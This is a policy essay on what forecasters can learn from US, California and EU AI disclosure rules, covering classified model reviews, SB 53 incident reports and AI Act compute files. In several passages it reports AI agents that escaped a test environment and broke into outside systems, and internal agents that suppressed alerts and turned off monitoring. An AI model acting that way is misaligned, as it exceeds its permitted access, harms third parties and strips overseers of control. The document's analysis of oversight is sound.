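Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule about private data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make them is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. In 1979 the government used this law to get a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A developer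 that tests its model with hard questions about nuclear weapon design could therefore create Restricted Data. The exception covers only the weapons information in the model's answers, not the company's compute figures or its scores on unrelated tests.

### The 2026 order and its secret framework

Classification became much more important to AI policy on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, which officials will use to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

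Biden's order set a public threshold of 10^26 training operations, which anyone could compare with outside estimates. Trump's order does not define a covered model, and classified tests determine which models are covered. A forecaster who hears that a new model is covered learns that it has strong cyber capabilities by the government's standards, but not what it can do or how much more capable it is than earlier models.

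The review can also distort the public record of progress, because forecasters could mistake a new or longer delay for a slowdown. If METR's 89-day doubling time for task length still held and the review delayed release by the full 30 days, the best public model would be about a fifth behind the best unreleased one on that measure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A 90-day delay would put the public model a full doubling behind.

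The White House finalized the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the framework, the terms for companies and the legal authority behind it, and sued four federal agencies on September 1. Writing for the plaintiff, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order describes the process as voluntary, but outsiders cannot check how voluntary it is in practice without seeing the terms.

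A White House spokesperson said that just because things are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. Under the Freedom of Information Act, however, the government needs an exemption to withhold an unclassified record. In September it reached an agreement with Protect Democracy, but it then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, said it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a small news site, summarizes the list of records that the government had to provide:

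| Records | Pages | Exemptions | Government's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | The framework |
| Draft executive order, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authority |
| 28 messages to AI companies, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Names of trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model |

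Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3 instead of the Defense Production Act, whose confidentiality clause applies only to information collected under that Act. It also claimed Exemption 1, saying disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed.

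The claim about trusted partners may not fit within the limits on classification. The government says it derived their names from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. A customer list ordinarily belongs to the company, which supports withholding the names under Exemption 4 better than under Exemption 1. The government could respond that its decision about which customers to approve is its own information, even if companies supplied every name.

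The list of withheld messages suggests that by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were treating at least one model as covered. The government disclosed the June 25 date to justify withholding the messages. The date would be more useful to forecasters if they also knew which capability had made the model count as covered.

### The Center's agreements and publications

Until mid-2026, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department both tested new models and published some of its findings. Under Biden it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

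In 2024 the office signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers. The office could still publish results, and in December 2024 it released a joint report with its British counterpart on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model the office had tested. Forecasters could use this result because the report named the models and compared them on the same tasks. Two or three such reports a year would have given forecasters a series of independent results, at least for the companies that took part.

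In May 2026 the Center announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but White House officials told it to remove the announcement. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes both instructions to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI, whose models the Center tests, argued for preserving the Center's power.

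The Center kept testing models, according to two people who spoke to Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos and Fable, though its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. A forecaster would want to know what the testers found. The restriction would be evidence of rapid progress if the model had greatly outperformed earlier ones, but evidence of politics if officials were reacting to something else, such as a dispute with the company.

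By early November the Center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared officials might alter or soften the Center's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. The arrangement might also affect public access to records, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president.

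The Center is still publicly active. In October it issued guidance with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency on how companies should handle AI agents that escape their controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to voluntarily share details of such incidents and near-misses with the government and, where appropriate, with the public as early as feasible.

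One of the Center's partners also still publishes test results. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, developed 600 chemistry questions under an agreement with the Center. It tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These figures cover only one point in time. To measure a trend, a forecaster would also need each model's score and release date, or the same summary repeated every few months.

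The US government's caution may also limit what forecasters learn from foreign sources. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings, so a long delay in its testing would deprive forecasters of independent results. A British minister later said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

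### How much could officials safely publish?

Publishing some test results would help attackers find a weakness before anyone had fixed it. A high score for an unreleased model may also encourage a foreign intelligence service to steal the model, and classified tests can reveal what the government knows about an adversary's weapons or methods. Car crash tests, whose results the US government publishes, are an imperfect comparison because a car's safety rating does not help anyone cause a crash.

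Test questions need protection even when they contain nothing dangerous. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on familiar questions than on new ones. If the government published its questions, later scores would be less reliable. This is a reason to withhold the questions but not the scores, which are all that forecasters need.

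Forecasters may not need exact scores. Suppose the government measures the length of cyber task that the best model can complete, and announces only the quarter in which any model first passes 1 hour, 8 hours and 64 hours. Each level is three doublings above the last, so if the first two announced quarters are 12 months apart, the doubling time is about 4 months. Rounding to the nearest quarter could make each date wrong by up to 1.5 months, so the true interval would be between 9 and 15 months and the doubling time between 3 and 5 months. A third announcement another 12 months later would narrow the range to between 3.5 and 4.5 months. Officials would not have to name a company, describe a vulnerability or publish any test questions.

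Anthropic has already published a figure from work on a far more sensitive subject. In August 2025, it reported that a system for detecting dangerous nuclear questions was 96% accurate in early tests. It had developed the system with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Publishing the percentage did not require revealing any weapons information.

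Security officials could object that even a date is sensitive when only four or five companies can build such models. Readers may guess which company passed the 64-hour level, especially if it has just completed a large data center, and thieves would know where to find the model. Officials could reduce this risk by waiting six months to announce the date. With a 4-month doubling time, the task length would have grown almost threefold by then. Forecasters could still estimate the growth rate as accurately as before, so long-term forecasts would lose much less accuracy than forecasts of the next year.

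Officials could also release only the results that suit them. The White House might announce a new level when it wants support for more spending on cyber defense and stay silent when a result would embarrass a favored company. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". If officials decide each time whether to publish, a year without an announcement could mean slow progress or a decision not to publish. Forecasters could rely on the series only if the government fixed the test, the levels and the publication dates in advance, and announced on each date whether a model had reached a new level.

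## California's incident and risk reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on AI incidents. If the state publishes these reports, forecasters will get an official annual statistic about frontier AI. But the law defines an incident so narrowly that the first total could be close to zero, even though OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems more than once in 2026.

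### What developers publish

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year.

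Forecasters can use these documents to date advances in AI capability. For example, a company's framework might define a level at which a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company later reports that a new model has reached that level, forecasters have a date for that advance, and two such dates show how long it took to get from one level to the next. However, companies write their own frameworks, so one company's levels may not match another's. A company can also redefine its levels, although it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

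Developers may redact these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require developers to state training compute in either document, so a forecaster may learn only that the model exceeded 10^26 operations, even if the developer redacts nothing.

### What only the state receives

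Section 22757.13(f) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, keeps three kinds of document out of public view by making them "exempt from the California Public Records Act". The exemption has no time limit, so a report from 2026 will still be exempt in 2036.

| Confidential document | Timing | Others who may receive it | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Annual anonymized totals from the Office |
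| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every three months | None named in the statute | None required |
| Report by a protected employee | When the employee makes it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Annual anonymized totals from the attorney general |

Exemptions from the Public Records Act generally let officials withhold a record but do not forbid them to release it. The Office could therefore publish part of an incident report if no other law prevented it. It has much less freedom with the internal-use summaries, because SB 53 also requires it to restrict "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know.

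This restriction affects the documents that would help forecasters most. If five large developers each send a summary every three months, the Office will receive 20 a year, all about models that may not yet be public. An official who reads them in order could see when companies began to worry that their internal models might evade control or carry out cyberattacks, perhaps months before the first public release. SB 53 does not require the Office to publish even the number of summaries it receives.

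The restriction may also cover some incident reports. Developers must state on the incident form whether an event was associated with internal use of a model. A report about an experimental model that escaped during testing could therefore count as related to internal use, and the Office would then have to limit access to it.

### The report due in January 2027

The annual report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed since its previous report. Subdivision (g)(2) forbids the Office to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits. This ban applies even if publishing the information would benefit the public. It is stricter than the rule for passing reports to other officials, which only requires the Office to "strongly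 consider" such risks.

These limits still allow useful statistics. A developer must give the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The Office could use these answers to publish the number of incidents each quarter, the number of each type and the share that involved internal use. These figures would not normally reveal a trade secret, although readers might guess which company was responsible if only a few were reporting.

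The form does not have to ask when the developer discovered the incident, but forecasters would want to know. OpenAI, for example, did not identify the June 2026 breach of the Australian health portal until August. If the Office recorded the dates of both the incident and its discovery, it could publish the typical delay, and forecasters could estimate how many recent incidents were still missing from the total. Without the discovery date, a drop in the last quarter of the year might only mean that companies had not yet found that quarter's incidents.

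SB 53 requires the Office to send the report to the legislature and the governor. The law does not explicitly require publication, but the state lists the report in its online register of agency reports, which has a column for links to the reports. The register gives due dates from 2027 to 2038. The Office does not appear to have published a count of the reports it received in 2026.

The Office could help forecasters by announcing the format now, including whether it will give quarterly figures and show a total of zero as zero. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the state's early decisions, such as how it sorts incident information, to shape its approach for years. Michael Chen, a member of their writing group, has since joined the Office, and another member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

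### Did OpenAI have to report the 2026 intrusions?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it was a critical safety incident. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
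- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that it did a billion dollars of damage. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialized. By that description, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. But the law also covers deception, even when nobody is hurt, and CalMatters leaves that out.

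Some of OpenAI's other incidents look more like deception. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI could argue that an agent that openly disables a monitor has not deceived anyone, or that the event didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The developer is the first to decide whether these conditions apply, and outsiders cannot check its decision because any report is confidential.

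The training threshold leaves out other incidents. Developers have to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, and the law merely encourages them to report incidents that involve smaller ones. If an agent built on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stole a hospital's records, its developer would not have to tell the Office. Better training methods could reduce the number of reported incidents by letting developers build equally capable agents with less compute.

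On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to report under SB 53. Bonta may have concluded that the company had no duty to report, he may have found broader claims more useful, or OpenAI may have filed a confidential report.

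Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Office's first report could still give a total of only two or three incidents, because losing control of an agent is not reportable in itself. A forecaster who didn't know this might conclude from the report that losses of control were rare.

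### What a rising count would mean

The number of incidents that developers report in a year is roughly the product of four quantities:

N = A × r × d × q

A is the number of times agents run, r is the fraction of runs that end in an incident, d is the fraction of those incidents that developers detect, and q is the fraction of detected incidents that they judge reportable. If each run became half as likely to end in an incident, but companies ran agents three times as often and detected 60% of incidents instead of 30%, the report would show three times as many incidents. SB 53 does not require the Office to publish A, d or q, so forecasters could not work out r from the total.

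Even r would be an imperfect measure of capability. More capable models can break out of stronger test environments, but developers also strengthen those environments, and a capable model with good safeguards may cause no incidents. Descriptions of individual incidents would be more useful, but anonymized totals leave them out.

Small incident counts also make trends hard to detect. If the Office reports three incidents in the first year and six in the second, the doubling may be due to chance. If nine independent incidents were each equally likely to fall in either year, at least six would fall in the second year about 25% of the time. The Office would need several more years of data, or much larger counts, to show a clear trend.

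Companies may also send their reports elsewhere. SB 53 lets the Office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with SB 53 by following the federal standard, which does not have to include reporting to California. If three of five large developers did this, the state's count could fall sharply even if the number of incidents did not. To keep readers from mistaking this for a drop in incidents, the Office could state in each annual report how many developers still report to it.

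### The November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including recent hacks by AI agents. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 16, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that it recommends wider incident reporting and shortening the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

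A wider definition would make the statistic much more informative, because the count would include intrusions that hurt nobody. It would also make counts harder to compare across years. If developers reported two incidents under the old definition and 40 the next year under a new one, forecasters could not tell how much of the increase was real. The Office could help by applying both definitions to the same year's reports. Forecasters could then rescale the earlier figures, but only roughly. If 40 incidents met the new definition and two met the old one, they would multiply earlier counts by 20. One more incident under the old definition would reduce that multiplier to about 13, and one fewer would raise it to 40.

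The shorter, two-day deadline matters more to officials than to forecasters. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, so the public knew about it well before August 5, when a 15-day deadline counted from the announcement would have passed. An annual total would be almost the same under either deadline. Companies would know less about an incident after two days than after 15, so the Office would have to correct more early reports before counting them.

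According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants a different change to SB 53. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. They would probably then detect more incidents, which would increase d in the formula above. The requirement would not cover an agent that turned off OpenAI's own monitoring, because no other organization would be affected. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

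Starting December 7, legislators can introduce bills to make these changes, and an ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. The annual reports due in January 2027 and January 2028 would use the current definition, and the January 2029 report would be the first to cover a full year under a new one. A special session or an urgency bill could speed this up.

### Disclosing the compute used to automate AI research

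The most valuable recommendation for forecasters is that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. It is also the hardest to assess, because it is unclear from CalMatters' summary who would receive the figures. SB 53 uses "publish" for documents that developers post on their websites and "disclose" for urgent warnings about threats to life, which they send to an authority such as the police. So a bill that required developers only to "disclose" their compute could create another confidential report.

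The panel's other proposals favor confidential reporting too. Licensed private evaluators would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. If developers also reported compute confidentially, California officials could calculate how fast each company was shifting resources to automated research. Forecasters would still rely on what companies chose to publish.

Some companies already publish similar figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of AI-led research and of how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the law should require AI developers to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up AI development. OpenAI would therefore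 find it difficult to argue that every such figure must stay secret.

OpenAI's update also shows why a law would need a precise definition. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at the company's list prices, up 62% from September. At that monthly rate, use would grow about 330-fold in a year, but two months of data are too little to make that a credible forecast. The figure also depends on prices. If OpenAI halved its prices and researchers used the same amount of compute, reported use would fall by half.

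Counting operations or chip-hours would avoid the price problem, but the state would still have to define "automate". If a company uses 5% of its compute to run research agents, and those agents start experiments that use another 30%, the company could report 5% or 35%. Switching from the narrow definition to the broad one would increase its reported share sevenfold with no change in its research. A useful law would fix one definition and require the figure every quarter. Companies that objected to publishing absolute amounts could publish an index instead.

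### New York and Illinois

Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and issue annual reports. Forecasters could eventually compare those reports with California's if both states define an incident the same way.

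Access to an individual report depends on whether the state's AI law exempts the whole document, as California's SB 53 does. Without such an exemption, the state's general records law would apply. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets an agency withhold commercial information if disclosure would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Illinois' Freedom of Information Act has a similar test, though it would have to be read alongside the state's law on SB 315 reports. Under either state's test, a researcher could argue that details of a retired model no longer help competitors. That argument isn't available under California's blanket exemption or, since 2019, under the federal test.

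Forecasters who added the states' totals might count an incident more than once, because a developer may have to report it in each state. If California reported 12 incidents, New York nine and Illinois 10, the number of distinct incidents could be from 12 to 31. Readers could not remove the duplicates using anonymized totals. State officials could compare the reports and publish a combined count, if their laws allowed them to share the records.

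### Does confidentiality make companies more candid?

Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies will describe their mistakes more fully if competitors and journalists cannot read the reports. Critics can reply that SB 53 requires companies to report either way. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

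The $1 million penalty may not be enough to make a company report an incident. It is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that SB 53 counts as large. If a company thought the state had a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty would be $200,000. Reporting the incident might cost more if it led to an investigation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, which could have made unreported incidents easier to find. Legislators removed the audits to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 still protects employees who report violations, so a company can't assume that an incident will stay secret.

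A legal duty also does little to make a report detailed. The form requires a "short and plain statement", which a company's lawyers could satisfy with two sentences. Confidentiality might encourage engineers to explain more, such as which warning signs they missed. These details would help officials prevent the next incident, and forecasters could also learn from them if officials could publish a version without the sensitive parts.

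SB 53 shields companies' reports from public requests, but the attorney general can still read a report and sue the company that wrote it. NASA's aviation reporting system gives much stronger protection. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, does not collect the reports and generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA also publishes many of the reports after removing identifying details. Anonymity works better in aviation because thousands of pilots file reports, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

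The dispute between Bonta and OpenAI offers some evidence that a company under investigation may share little even when the law compels it to respond. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to The Vanguard USA, his complaint says the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. Even if Bonta is right, a company has more reason to withhold information when responding to a subpoena in a dispute that could lead to a lawsuit than when filing a routine report.

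The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is also weaker for dates and totals than for detailed accounts. An engineer may hesitate to explain a colleague's mistake if the explanation will become public, but has much less reason to worry about the incident being included in a statewide count. California could keep the written accounts confidential and still publish the number of incidents by type and quarter.

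Outsiders may be able to use the first annual report to check how complete the reporting is. They could count the 2026 incidents that companies or victims have made public and that clearly meet the legal definition, then compare that count with the Office's total. If the Office's total is lower, either developers failed to report some incidents or the Office has not yet reviewed them. If it is higher, the confidential system captured incidents the public didn't know about.

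## The European Union's AI Office and its confidential files

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their training compute to anyone, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models on the EU market to record it and give the figure to officials who ask. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could therefore collect a series of compute figures from most of the leading companies. The Act does not require the Office to publish any of them.

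### One model's path through the Act

Suppose a US company decides on January 10 to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and release it in Europe in September. The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the company learns that the model will. This company would therefore have to notify the Commission by January 24, months before outsiders can test the model.

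The company has to include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let companies estimate their compute with an error of up to 30%. If compute grows 5x a year, growth calculated from two such estimates a year apart could be anywhere from 2.7x to 9.3x. That range is far narrower than outside estimates of closed models allow.

The Act also covers the case where a large model writes training data for a smaller one, which the US proposal of 2024 did not. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, include pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in a model's training compute. An official would have to adjust for this before comparing the company's figure with Epoch AI's, which covers only the final training run.

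The company must also keep technical documentation on the model. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required contents, which includes the number of parameters, the amount of training data, training compute, training time and energy use. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also include evaluation results. An official with these files for several generations of models could separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

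However, the company only has to hand over the documentation "upon request", according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The Commission can also set common methods for measuring compute and energy, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which it gave the energy method low priority for 2026. Until the Commission sets that method, one company might include the electricity for cooling its chips while another leaves it out.

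Most leading developers also follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Those who sign agree to send the AI Office a report on each such model's capabilities, risks and safeguards by the time they release it. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it, and they generally update it every six months for their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others, have signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

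If the model later causes a serious incident, the company must tell the AI Office "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The Code's deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unlike California's law, the Code covers a serious breach even if nobody is hurt and the damage is small, so Europe's count of incidents could be much higher than California's for the same year. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act.

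| Item | Recipient | Timing | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Commission | Within two weeks | An entry in the Commission's list of models |
| Technical documentation, including compute and energy | AI Office, national authorities | On request | None required |
| Model report under the Code | AI Office | By release, then updates | A summary, if needed to manage systemic risk |
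| Serious incident report | AI Office, national authorities where appropriate | Two to 15 days under the Code | None required |
| Summary of training content | Public | By release | The summary itself |

The Act's recitals generally exclude models that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. If a developer kept its best model for its own researchers, the AI Office might have no file on it, while California would still receive summaries of the risks from the model's internal use.

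### The list, the training summaries and the Code's summaries

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet. Even a complete list would add little to Epoch's, because it does not have to include compute figures. It also would not show which models used more than 10^25 FLOP, since the Commission can add models below that threshold that it considers risky, and a company can argue that a model above it should stay off the list.

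The date on which each model is added to the list could be more informative. If the Commission added models soon after notification, forecasters would learn of large training runs months before the models were released. Companies would probably object that this revealed their plans to competitors, and the trade-secret clause gives the Commission a reason to wait until release. A list of released models would still help with closed models for which Epoch has no estimate, though only by suggesting a minimum for their training compute.

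The Act's other public document, the summary of training content, is mainly for copyright holders. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it describes the kinds of data a developer used and lists the large public datasets. The Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* sets the format, which has only three size ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, belongs in the top range, and so would a model trained on ten times as much data. So an outsider who knew a model's parameter count still couldn't calculate its training compute from the summary.

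In August 2026, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for these summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most of the 38 summaries the group graded scored a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, an omission that may be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna. The group found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax.

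The grades mostly reflect what copyright holders need, such as the names of the websites companies copied. For forecasters, the most useful detail may be the date each model reached the market. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, so readers can match dates to models. Google uses one document for a whole family, including models it trained differently.

Under the Code, companies also publish shortened versions of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. A company could publish the risk level a model reached but leave out the model's compute and exact test scores. The AI Office would see most of what the public version omits.

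### The information requests of August 2026

Until August 2, 2026, the Commission could not fine a developer for withholding information. The AI Office relied on informal talks about compliance, which the Commission still calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information. The Office's early files may therefore contain the least information about the companies that matter most to forecasts.

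The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor joined the informal talks. AIAL's researchers had counted 20 missing summaries earlier that month, so the Office was probably looking at companies they had missed.

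These requests can cover any document needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, including the Annex XI file. Companies risk fines if they give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Office may now hold compute figures for several leading models, but outsiders can't tell, because the Commission hasn't published which companies received requests or how they answered.

The number of companies that answered questions about safety is uncertain. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq, however, gives that number for the copyright requests. When a reporter asked in September which model versions were involved, the Commission declined to give details, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

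The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. If it published the test results, they would help forecasters more than answers about company procedures.

### Does the Act confuse regulators with the public?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, inspections and investigations, security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers.

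Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the Act fails to distinguish between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence. He says this lets companies use trade secrets to keep regulators from seeing information they need. He proposes secure facilities where experts could examine sensitive material, and a 30-day deadline for companies to justify confidentiality claims.

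For general-purpose models, the AI Act does distinguish between disclosure to authorities and disclosure to the public. Article 53 requires developers to give technical documentation to authorities on request and to make the training summary "publicly available". Articles 53 and 55 both require officials to protect what they obtain, "including trade secrets", which would make no sense if companies could withhold trade secrets from them. Gauci also quotes Article 78 as saying that confidentiality must not "prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but Article 78 does not contain those words.

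His practical concern is more convincing. A company could argue that a figure isn't strictly necessary, and Article 78 has no procedure for settling the dispute quickly. The larger companies' hesitation in early 2026 fits this concern, although the Commission could not yet fine them. The August requests are a better test, because a company that gives an incomplete answer now risks a penalty.

The Act is much less clear about what happens to information once officials have it. Article 78 doesn't specify when a compute figure stops being confidential, or whether officials may publish an average that includes it. It does require them to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Office deleted each model's compute figure after assessing the model, it would lose the record it needs to track how compute grows. It could instead treat this tracking as part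 of its work on systemic risk and keep the figures for that purpose.

Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. European and British officials, for example, could compare figures and improve their forecasts without disclosing anything to the public.

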